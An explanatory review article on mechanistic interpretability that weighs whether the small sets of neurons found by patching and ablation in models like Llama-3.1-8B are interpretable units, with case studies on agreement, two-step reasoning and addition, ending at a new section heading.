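# Sparse neuron sets and superposition: whether a few neurons carrying most of a task's causal effect are interpretable units

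## Neurons, features and what patching measures

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. A standing problem in the field is deciding which parts to divide the network into. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released language model from Meta, has about 459,000 *neurons*, each a single number that the network recomputes for every piece of text it reads. Most researchers in the field have assumed that neurons don't each stand for something a person could name, such as a plural noun or a closing bracket, and many train auxiliary networks to find better parts.

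Some recent experiments have reopened the question by overwriting neurons during a task and finding that a tiny minority accounts for most of the loss in performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that roughly a hundred neurons are enough to control whether Llama continues a sentence with a singular or a plural verb. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel et al., 2026) reports an automated search that found thousands of such groups, including a group of six neurons that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an".

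The question is whether "k neurons carry most of the effect on task T" implies that "each of these neurons, or the set of them, has a meaning that a person can state". The premise is a measurement of how a score changed when someone intervened on certain prompts. The conclusion is about what a neuron's activity signifies, and people will naturally take it to hold on untested text. The conclusion is stronger when it is about each neuron than when it is about the set, because a set might do something nameable, like making "are" more likely relative to "is", while no single member does. Shilov and colleagues point out a similar gap on the causal side, since a group can be necessary for a behaviour without each member being necessary.

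### Where a neuron sits

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, carries one vector per token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Each layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Llama and most other recent models use a *gated* MLP:

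$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

Here $x$ is the normalised residual vector, which two matrices each expand into a longer vector. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\cdot\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, acts on each entry of the first vector, and $\odot$ multiplies the result by the second vector entry by entry. The down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ then maps the product $h$ back to the width of the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, $h$ has 14,336 entries in each of the 32 layers.

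Below, "neuron" means one entry of $h$, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. A neuron's value can be positive or negative because the $W_{\text{up}}$ factor can have either sign, and Arora and colleagues attach a plus or minus sign to the neurons they list in their case studies.

The exact location matters because asking whether a *coordinate* has a meaning only makes sense where the architecture favours particular coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors with which a network first encodes its tokens. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix $M$ and multiply the weights that read the embeddings by $M^{-1}$, the two changes cancel and the model computes the same outputs, but the coordinates hold different numbers. Nothing in the architecture favours the old coordinates over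 the new ones, so we have no reason to expect either set to be meaningful.

The MLP's output $m$ is in nearly the same position. It goes into the residual stream, and later blocks read the stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in the weights. (The normalisation step doesn't get in the way. It divides by the size of the vector, which a rotation leaves alone, and its learned scales can move into the next matrix.)

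The same trick fails for $h$, because the nonlinearity treats each coordinate separately. For example, the simpler nonlinearity ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. Rotating $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$, so the rotation has changed the function. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes that the architecture singles out a *privileged basis*, and they normally reserve the word "neuron" for such axes. They also warn that a privileged basis only somewhat encourages features to line up with the axes, and that features often don't.

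Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use "neuron" more broadly, for any coordinate of a model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Their finding that neurons make poor units is therefore partly about coordinates like those of $m$. Arora and colleagues think this choice explains much of the gap earlier work found between neurons and learned units.

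### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the subject being plural or the text being in French. Elhage and colleagues concede that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. Their working definition is, roughly, a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron of its own. On that definition, features and neurons don't match only because real networks are too small, which is a substantive claim about why neurons might not be interpretable units.

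Most work also assumes that features are *directions* in activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $s_i$, the activation vector is approximately $s_1 W_1 + s_2 W_2 + \dots$. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of that space, so a feature's direction may or may not line up with a neuron.

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several apparently unrelated properties. Researchers usually observe this by reading the texts on which the neuron is most active. The properties may be related in a way the observer doesn't recognize. For example, a neuron that tracked entropy would respond to heat in some texts and to the mixing of gases in others, and these would seem unrelated to someone who had never studied thermodynamics.

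*Superposition* is the hypothesis that polysemanticity arises because the network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, using overlapping directions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes interference. If two features of unit length lie 85 degrees apart, one of them at full strength adds about 0.09 to the reading of the other. Toy models confirm that a network can tolerate this when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together. Superposition implies polysemanticity, since with more features than neurons some neurons have to respond to more than one. A polysemantic neuron does not imply superposition, though people often infer it, because such a neuron can arise in at least three other ways.

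A layer can represent fewer features than it has neurons, in perpendicular directions, and those directions can still run diagonally across the neuron axes. A natural way for a small network to multiply $x$ by $y$ is to use the identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$, with some neurons that respond to $x+y$ and others that respond to $x-y$. An experimenter who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time will find a neuron that fires when either is large, and will call it polysemantic. Yet there are only two quantities in two dimensions, and a rotation recovers both. A privileged basis does not necessarily prevent this misalignment. When features are rare, the penalty for it is small, because it causes trouble only when two features are present together.

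Some features might also not be directions. For example, moderate activity along a direction might signal one property and strong activity another. Neurons aligned with that direction would respond to both properties, and neither rotating the directions nor adding more of them would separate the two. Many successful methods treat features as directions, which suggests that much of what networks store has that form, though not necessarily all of it.

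The last possibility is a code with no features in it. Ten neurons that are either on or off can label 1,024 memorised items in binary. Each neuron is then on for 512 items that may have nothing in common. The labels of two items typically share about half of their active neurons, so the labels are far from perpendicular. Training is unlikely to produce the extreme versions found in theoretical proofs, because those need implausibly precise weights. A milder version is conceivable where a network has to memorise a lot of unstructured data.

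Superposition may well account for a good share of the polysemantic neurons in language models. The cause of polysemanticity matters because it determines the remedy. A rotation is enough if the features are merely diagonal to the neuron axes, while superposition requires a dictionary with more entries than the layer has dimensions, and neither method helps with a binary code.

Such dictionaries are what *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) supply. An SAE is a separate network that someone trains on a model's activations, to rebuild each activation vector from a few active units out of a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Marks and colleagues,

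$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

where the $v_i$ are learned directions, the $f_i(x)$ are their strengths on this input (nearly all of them zero), $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is what the SAE fails to rebuild. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active units. Their dictionaries had 64 times as many entries as the vectors had dimensions, and the leftover $\varepsilon$ amounted to between 1 and 15 percent of the variance. A *transcoder* has a similar design but a different target: it reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so that its units stand in for the layer's computation as well as for its contents. *Learned feature* will mean a unit from either kind of network. Whether a learned feature is a feature in the earlier sense is an open question in each case.

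### Overwriting a neuron

To find out whether a neuron matters for a behaviour, experimenters change its value during a run and watch the output. They have to choose what to put in its place. Suppose a neuron has the value 2.0 when Llama reads "The parents" and is about to choose between "are" and "is". (The numbers here and below are invented.)

| Intervention | Replacement for 2.0 | What it takes away |
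|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Everything the neuron contributed, including what it contributes on every prompt |
| Mean ablation | 1.1, its average over a dataset | Whatever varies from prompt to prompt |
| Resampling | 0.3, its value on another prompt of the same kind, such as "The athlete"; then repeat with other draws | Whatever varies, using only values that really occur |
| Patching | 0.4, its value on a chosen prompt, "The parent" | The difference between the two prompts, here grammatical number |

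Zero has no special status as a replacement value for a neuron's activation. If a neuron stays around 1.1 on all text, later layers may have adapted to that value, and a zero would be an unusual signal to them. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that zero ablation typically puts a network outside the range of activations it met in training. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean ablation and resampling keep the model closer to its usual state and delete only the information that varies across the dataset. If every prompt in the dataset is an English sentence that needs a verb next, these methods preserve whatever the neuron contributes to representing that fact.

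Mean ablation and resampling can still give different results. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 1, a value it never takes. Resampling inserts 0 or 2 each time and averages the effects, which in a nonlinear network generally differs from the effect of inserting 1.

Patching allows the most control. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patch in activations from "The Louvre is in" and you find the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patch in activations from an Italian version of the sentence and you find the parts that deal with the language. They also separate two directions of the experiment. Putting values from the altered prompt into the original run tests which activations are *necessary* to maintain the behaviour,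 and putting original values into the altered run tests which are *sufficient* to restore it. Neither result implies the other. (Terms vary between papers. For Heimersheim and Nanda, resample ablation is another name for patching in the first of these directions.)

The experimenter also needs a number to watch. Before a model turns its output into probabilities it gives every candidate token a score, the *logit*. The usual measure for a task with a right and a wrong answer is the *logit difference*:

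$$m = \text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is})$$

Converting logits to probabilities divides all candidates by the same total, so $m$ also equals $\log p(\text{are}) - \log p(\text{is})$. An intervention that makes all verbs more likely raises both terms and leaves $m$ unchanged, which is desirable when studying grammatical number. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the measure because it controls for such effects, and adds that raw probability can miss components that suppress the correct answer.

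When there is no wrong answer to compare with, researchers can measure how much the whole distribution over next tokens changed. Shilov and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, where $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ is the distribution after the intervention. KL divergence is zero if nothing changed and reflects any change in the distribution, whereas a logit difference reflects only a contrast chosen in advance, so "large effect" means different things in the two literatures.

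### Ranking neurons and scoring a set

Testing 459,000 neurons one at a time would take 459,000 runs per prompt, so most experiments rank neurons with an estimate first. Write $a$ for a neuron's activation. The exact effect of patching is the score with the neuron overwritten minus the score without:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The simplest *attribution score* replaces this by a straight-line extrapolation from the original run:

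$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}$$

The estimate is the change in activation times the slope of the score. Computing it for every neuron takes two forward runs and one backward pass. In the example, if the slope is 0.5, the estimate is $(0.4 - 2.0) \times 0.5 = -0.8$ for patching, $(1.1 - 2.0) \times 0.5 = -0.45$ for mean ablation, and $-1.0$ for zero ablation. Arora and colleagues subtract in the other order, so a neuron that supports the right answer scores positive. Shilov and colleagues have no second prompt. They take the absolute value of activation times slope, with the log-probability of the model's top token as the score.

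The estimate is accurate only if the score changes in a nearly straight line between the two activations. If a real patch lowered the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.0, the true effect would be $-1.0$ and the estimate would be a fifth too small. Marks and colleagues found the approximation accurate for most of their units but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the slope over ten points between the two activations, a method known as integrated gradients. *RelP* (2025) keeps the one-pass method but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution technique. In its tests on a task about which of two people receives an object, the new score tracks real patching more closely. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for the score's curvature. A careful study uses these scores only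 to pick candidates and then intervenes on the unmodified model.

Having picked a set $C$, the experimenter asks how much of the behaviour it carries. Let $m(M)$ be the average score of the full model on the task, $m(\varnothing)$ the score with every candidate neuron ablated, $m(C)$ the score with everything ablated *except* $C$, and $m(M \setminus C)$ the score with only $C$ ablated. Marks and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues after them, use

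$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The best possible values are 1 and 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower number is better. The word also names an unrelated property of attribution methods, that the scores add up to the output. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ removes the score the model gets with no information about the particular sentence.

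Suppose the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0, which falls to 0.5 with all neurons at their means. With only 100 neurons live, it is 3.3, so faithfulness is $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 0.8$. With those 100 ablated and the others restored, it is 1.2, so completeness is $0.7/3.5 = 0.2$. Both results are strong. If the second experiment had instead given 3.65, completeness would be 0.9, and the 100 neurons would nearly suffice for the task even though removing them barely affected the model's performance. The two numbers need not add up to 1, so a paper that reports only one leaves it unclear either whether the neurons suffice or whether the model needs them. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the ablation removes neurons that were pushing towards the wrong answer.

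Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) argue in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that faithfulness is what justifies studying a small part of a model in place of the whole, and that measuring overlap with a previously known set is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. That seems right, but neither formula covers what a neuron responds to or prompts outside the dataset, and researchers disagree about both.

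### Three views

The *neuron view* is that small groups of a model's own neurons are usable units for explaining at least some of its behaviours. Arora et al. and Shilov et al. defend somewhat different forms of this view.

On the *feature view*, which draws on work by Elhage et al. and Marks et al., an influential neuron usually mixes several features, and the interpretable unit is a direction that has to be learned.

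According to the *influence-only view*, a large patching effect shows that a neuron influences the score on the prompts tested, but does not show what the neuron represents. This view draws support from Heimersheim and Nanda's rule that patching supports no claims beyond the prompts it used.

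## Small neuron circuits on chosen tasks

Researchers first looked for neurons with a causal role in smaller models. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, studied GPT-2 with a statistical method that splits an effect into the routes by which it travels. They changed the person in prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured how much of the shift between "he" and "she" went through each neuron and attention head. A small part of the network carried most of it. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, found a handful of MLP neurons behind each fact in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Suppressing or amplifying those neurons made the right answer less or more probable. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues,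 2024) mainly disputed the interpretation of this effect rather than its existence, arguing that the same methods also work on points of grammar and that the patterns such neurons store don't amount to knowledge.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama

The most careful recent case for small neuron sets also comes from grammar. Arora and colleagues reused a test on which Marks and colleagues had found much smaller circuits with SAEs than with neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has to continue the start of a sentence with a verb that agrees with the subject. The test has four templates, and every prompt has a partner that differs only in whether the relevant noun is singular or plural.

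| Template | Prompt and right verb | Partner and right verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Verb inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Verb after a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

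For each template, they used 300 pairs to rank the candidates by attribution score, kept the top $k$, and set all the others to their means. They then computed faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs. Repeating this for many values of $k$ shows which kind of candidate scores well on both measures with the smallest circuit.

A circuit of 200 neurons may contain fewer than 200 different neurons, because the same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two candidates. Counted this way, a five-word prompt offers more than two million candidates. When the candidates are MLP neurons, the attention blocks keep running, so the circuit stands in for the model's MLP layers, not the whole model. The 40 held-out pairs follow the same templates as the other 300, so a good score doesn't show that the same neurons handle agreement in ordinary prose.

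The learned features in the comparison came from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Each SAE's dictionary had eight times as many entries as the vectors had dimensions. The SAE circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra node.

Arora and colleagues made two changes to the earlier procedure. The first was to measure neurons at the hidden activations $h$, before the down-projection, instead of using the coordinates of the MLP's output. This alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They hypothesize that this is because $h$ has a privileged basis and the output doesn't, and the attribution scores fit that hypothesis. Scores for hidden activations had a wider spread and more extreme values. A circuit takes the highest scores first, so it needs fewer units when a few scores are extreme. The highest-scoring output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two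 layers, whereas the highest-scoring neurons were spread over the depth of the model.

### From Integrated Gradients to RelP

Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features after the first change. The second change was to the ranking method. The first experiments used *Integrated Gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* as a way to divide a network's output among its inputs. Marks and colleagues had adapted it to internal activations. If a neuron has activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the partner, its score is

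$$\mathrm{IG} = (a - a')\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a' + \alpha(a - a')} d\alpha$$

where $m$ is the logit difference. If only one neuron moved, this score would match the exact effect of patching it, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But giving every neuron a run of its own would cost more than patching them one by one. In practice many neurons move together, and ten sample points stand in for the integral, which takes ten backward passes. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work that found the result noisy in deep models.

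*RelP* takes one backward pass. Arora and colleagues developed the method concurrently with the team whose paper gave it that name, and they were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt as usual and store the activations.
2. Freeze three quantities at the values they had in that run: the number by which each normalisation divides, the factor $\sigma(z)$ inside each SiLU, and the weights with which each attention head mixes information from different tokens.
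3. Run one backward pass from the logit difference. Treat the frozen quantities as constants, and halve the gradient wherever the two branches of a gated MLP multiply.
4. Multiply the resulting slope for each neuron by the neuron's change in activation between the two prompts.

SiLU shows the reason for freezing most clearly. The function $z\cdot\sigma(z)$ has its minimum near $z = -1.28$, where its value is about $-0.28$ and its slope is zero. An ordinary gradient there would assign no effect to anything upstream, even though the function contributes $-0.28$. With $\sigma(z)$ frozen at 0.22, the slope is 0.22, and multiplying it by $z$ gives $-0.28$.

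Once everything in step 2 is frozen, the only nonlinearity left is the product in the gated MLP. Write a neuron's activation as $h = s\,g\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are the values from the gate and up branches and $s$ is the frozen factor. Multiplying each branch by its slope and adding up gives

$$g\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial g} + u\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial u} = g\,(s u) + u\,(s g) = 2h$$

which is twice what there is to distribute. The doubling happens again at every MLP on the way, so a path through five of them would count 32 times, and neurons with many MLPs between them and the output would rise in the ranking for no good reason. Halving the gradient at each product (the *half rule*) cancels this. The total then stays the same from layer to layer. The proof of this in the paper covers the version that multiplies a slope by the activation itself. With a difference between two prompts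 as the multiplier, the sum no longer has to come out exactly, although the ranking can still be good.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. So these neurons were enough to do the task with attention intact, and the remaining MLP neurons couldn't do it without them. The final test used the original model, so errors in RelP's approximation can't have inflated the result.

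RelP improved the neuron circuits more than the SAE circuits, helping slightly with SAEs on MLP outputs and not at all with SAEs on the residual stream. So part of the apparent advantage of learned features came from a weakness in how people ranked neurons. It's less clear that RelP is better in general. On a public benchmark for ranking larger parts of a model, such as attention heads and whole MLPs, its average error on Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as for the plain gradient estimate.

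### How far the agreement result extends

For many behaviours, nobody knows what the right partner prompt would be, so Arora and colleagues repeated the ranking without matched pairs. They used zero as the baseline, which made a neuron's RelP score its activation times its slope. Neurons again needed considerably smaller circuits than the other representations, and RelP again beat Integrated Gradients. Both results held when they ablated to zero instead of to the mean. However, only the ranking was done without pairs. The sentences still came from the templates, and the score was still the difference between two known verb forms.

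They also ran the paired test on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, against SAEs with about 16,000 entries and, for the 2B model, also 65,000. In the 2B model, hidden activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did. The neurons did slightly less well against SAEs than in Llama, and the paper describes them as approaching SAE performance or competitive with it. Wider SAEs made no significant difference.

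The connections between neurons are far less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, scored the possible connections between them, and pruned the weakest. They had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80 percent. A full account of how the model gets from noun to verb would need something like a diagram of those connections, which is too large to read the way one can read a list of 200 neurons.

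To learn what the neurons in a 500-node circuit for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars" respond to, Arora and colleagues read automatic descriptions of them and the texts that activated each one most. At the subject and the preposition after it, they generally found middle-layer neurons that track the noun's grammatical number. At the last noun, just before the verb, they found very late neurons that track the number of the upcoming verb. One neuron in layer 17 activates positively on plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 29 reacts before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch.

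The highest-scoring neuron, in layer 30, has a less clear meaning. Its strongest positive activations are on the English pronoun "it", and its strongest negative ones are on assorted Russian and Ukrainian nouns and pronouns. The automatic descriptions also need a knowledgeable reader. The top neuron at the subject position is described as "presence of the token 'podem'", which seems irrelevant unless the reader knows that *podem* is a plural Portuguese verb meaning "they can". The interpretations here depend partly on authors with linguistic training who knew what they were looking for. They may still be right, but the automatic descriptions alone would not have produced them.

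### From Dallas to Austin

After the one-step agreement task, Arora and colleagues studied a two-step task, in which the instruction-tuned version of Llama answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had studied this question in a Claude model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Using transcoders that span several layers, they found groups of learned features for the intermediate steps, such as a group for Texas. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether they could find the same steps in Llama's own neurons.

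They wrote 50 such questions. Because there was no wrong answer's logit to subtract, they used the sum of the five highest logits as the metric and kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum. This left 257 neurons on the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these by hand for their "particularly meaningful descriptions" and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

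The descriptions came from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron. A second model, trained for the purpose, predicted the neuron's real activations from each description, and the one that gave the best predictions was kept. The descriptions were therefore written independently of the Dallas task, which makes their match with it more impressive, though the match is loose in places. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'".

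To test each group, they multiplied the activations of all its neurons by a factor $\alpha$, chosen for that group between $-4$ and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, Llama still named state capitals, but those of other states. The sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer.

The most striking result concerns neuron 8079 in layer 23, whose description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues varied its activation from zero to twice the normal value on all 50 questions. Changing this one neuron flipped the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them, so that Llama would answer "Texas" rather than "Austin". The neuron's description, its position in the circuit and the effect of the intervention agree across many questions, which is about as good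 as evidence for a single interpretable neuron gets on a chosen task.

The evidence for the circuit as a whole is weaker. The 23 neurons whose descriptions made sense are 9 percent of the 257. Steering tests those descriptions, since a sensible description doesn't guarantee the expected effect, but there is no comparable test of the other 234 neurons.

Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons by hand before the analysis. These neurons are always active, so they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions, and the authors judged that they carried no useful information about the task. Seven of the 12 appear, without descriptions, in the results for another task, in which the model infers a user's gender. Several of the seven have average attribution scores as high as those of the best gender-related neurons. Removing the 12 was reasonable, but it implies that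 a high score isn't enough to make a neuron meaningful.

Another of their tasks was addition, with every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. To test how well each neuron's attribution score picks out sums ending in a given digit, they measured the probability that a random sum with that ending scores higher than a random sum without it. A score unrelated to the final digit would give 0.5. Every final digit had at least one neuron at 0.9 or above. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1, although its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. As a check, they looked for neurons that track remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found almost none, except one neuron each for 2 and 5, the factors of 10.

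### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, explain in more detail how neurons in the same model add. They compared ordinary sums with questions like "What month is six months after August?", and the equivalents for weekdays and for hours on a 24-hour clock. To answer the August question, Llama computes $6 + 8 = 14$ and then converts 14 to February. It doesn't count round the 12-month cycle, even though earlier research had found that language models represent months in a circle.

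The evidence for this comes from *distributed alignment search*. The method trains a small set of directions in the residual stream so that swapping activations along them between two prompts changes the answer in a predicted way. For example, swapping the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, swaps of the starting month and of the offset each succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Just after that MLP, swaps of the starting month succeeded far less often and swaps of the result worked almost perfectly, so the MLP is where the model combines the starting month and the offset.

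Swaps between tasks confirmed that the result is a plain number. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". In the other direction, inserting the result for "six months after August" into a sum made Llama answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers like 114 as matches, the prediction held in over 60 percent of cases, and the model never answered with a month.

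To find the neurons responsible, they looked at weights rather than attribution scores. Each neuron adds to the residual stream along a fixed direction $d_i$, set by the down-projection, and its activation only scales that direction. They computed how much of the direction lies in the subspace $R$ that carries the result:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R\,d_i\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

This value is 1 if the neuron writes entirely into the subspace and 0 if it writes entirely outside it. Few neurons had high values. With a cutoff of 0.4, there were 28 for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for the calendar tasks were among the 28 for addition, except one hours neuron, which was set aside.

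The 28 neurons make up 0.2 percent of the layer. Setting their activations to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 percent, while doing the same to the other 14,308 neurons instead left it at 86 percent. The rest of the model stayed intact in both cases, so these figures only show how much different neurons within one layer contribute and aren't comparable to the faithfulness scores for agreement. Most of the drop from 95 to 86 percent came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the cutoff missed some relevant neurons.

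The 28 neurons fall into groups by *Fourier period*. A Fourier feature with period $T$ represents a number $n$ as a position on a dial with $T$ marks, with coordinates $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$. For example, 22 is at 2 on the dials with 10 and 5 marks, and at 0 on the dial with 2. Llama uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal arithmetic and are unrelated to 7, 12 or 24. A neuron in the period-5 group has an activation that rises and falls every five steps as the sum increases, and it writes in the plane of the period-5 dial. For all 28 neurons, the period of the activation matches the period of the output, which is measured separately.

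The gated MLP lets a neuron multiply information about the two numbers. In the hours task, neuron 8887's gate branch is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its up branch is active when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. About 17 of the 28 neurons split the two numbers between their branches like this on the calendar tasks, while on ordinary sums both branches respond to both numbers.

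The meaning here belongs mostly to the group. Each neuron in the period-5 group pushes in its own fixed direction on the dial, and only the total points to the right mark. Each neuron's contribution can be described, but "the sum, modulo 5" describes the group. The two period-2 neurons come closer to being individually meaningful, because one is active for an even number plus an odd one and the other only for two even numbers. Without these two, the model's probability shifts to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

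Reuse across tasks makes this case stronger than most. Neuron 8409 behaves the same way for seven hours after 06:00 as for seven months after June, and a neuron that had only picked up on a quirk of the months prompts would not do that. However, all four tasks are additions, and Feucht and colleagues did not study subtraction (such as "four months before July") or other models.

### Turning on a task with a few dozen coordinates

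The experiments so far looked for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour it already showed. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) instead tried to produce a behaviour that was missing. A bare prompt like "Q: curtain, A:" doesn't specify whether to capitalise the word or translate it into French. Ten worked examples in the prompt normally solve this problem. Ernst and colleagues tried to get the same result by adjusting a few activations on the bare prompt.

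The activations they call neurons are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, taken at the last token, before the projection into the residual stream, rather than MLP neurons. No nonlinearity acts on these coordinates individually, so, like the coordinates of an MLP's output, they don't form a privileged basis.

The method first computes the average difference in each coordinate between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none. It multiplies this difference by a slope computed with rules like RelP's, and picks the $n$ coordinates with the largest expected effect. An optimiser then repeatedly revises both the choice of coordinates and the amount to add to each, to make the right answers more probable on training prompts. The table shows average accuracy on new prompts when $n = 64$, first for six tasks where the answer is not in the prompt (like translation) and then for six where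 it is (like picking the fruit from a list).

| Model | No intervention | 64 coordinates, no revision | 64 coordinates, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.02 / 0.28 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.98 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.53 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.96 |

Sixty-four coordinates are less than 0.1 percent of each model's total, and 4 to 32 were enough for many tasks. The results often matched those from putting ten examples in the prompt.

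The gap between the last two columns reflects the limits of ranking the coordinates only once. In a translation task, Ernst and colleagues adjusted the 16 coordinates with the highest expected effect one at a time, and some of them lowered the logit of the correct word. The best setting for one coordinate also depended on the setting of another. After they revised the selection, a substantial fraction of the coordinates in it were new.

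They also applied the method to open-ended writing, where the aim was to work a given concept into the model's answers. Similar concepts tended to get overlapping sets of coordinates, which is some evidence that the sets reflect content. But when they selected 256 coordinates for each of 150 very different concepts in Gemma-2-9B, 81 coordinates appeared in more than 80 percent of the sets. Those 81 can hardly stand for any particular concept, and presumably have some general role in getting a concept into the text.

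### What the authors conclude

| Work | What the interventions establish | What the authors infer |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Localisation: about 200 neuron positions carry agreement on four templates. Control: one neuron can switch answers from capital to state. | Neurons are a potentially interpretable basis, and researchers should exhaust it before turning to learned ones. |
| Feucht and colleagues | Localisation within one layer, and reuse of the same neurons on four kinds of addition. | Llama has a general addition mechanism, made of groups that each compute the sum for one period. |
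| Ernst and colleagues | Control: adjusting a few dozen attention coordinates elicits a task. | Sparse sets are a more interpretable unit for studying how models represent tasks. |

The inference about addition is the best supported of the three. Feucht and colleagues know what activates each neuron, what it writes and how the group's contributions add up, and they limit their claim to Llama-3.1-8B. The inference from attention coordinates goes furthest beyond its evidence. An optimiser found amounts to add to the coordinates that produce the right answers, which shows that the adjustment is sufficient, but a model that works from ten examples might rely on other coordinates.

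Arora and colleagues' argument is as much about method as about interpretability. If neurons give circuits as small as SAEs do, with no extra training, then anyone proposing a new kind of learned feature should have to show that it works better than neurons. This follows from the agreement results. Whether the neurons are interpretable depends on their descriptions, and on this question the authors are more cautious than their title. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to group them.

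## Neuron groups found across millions of prompts

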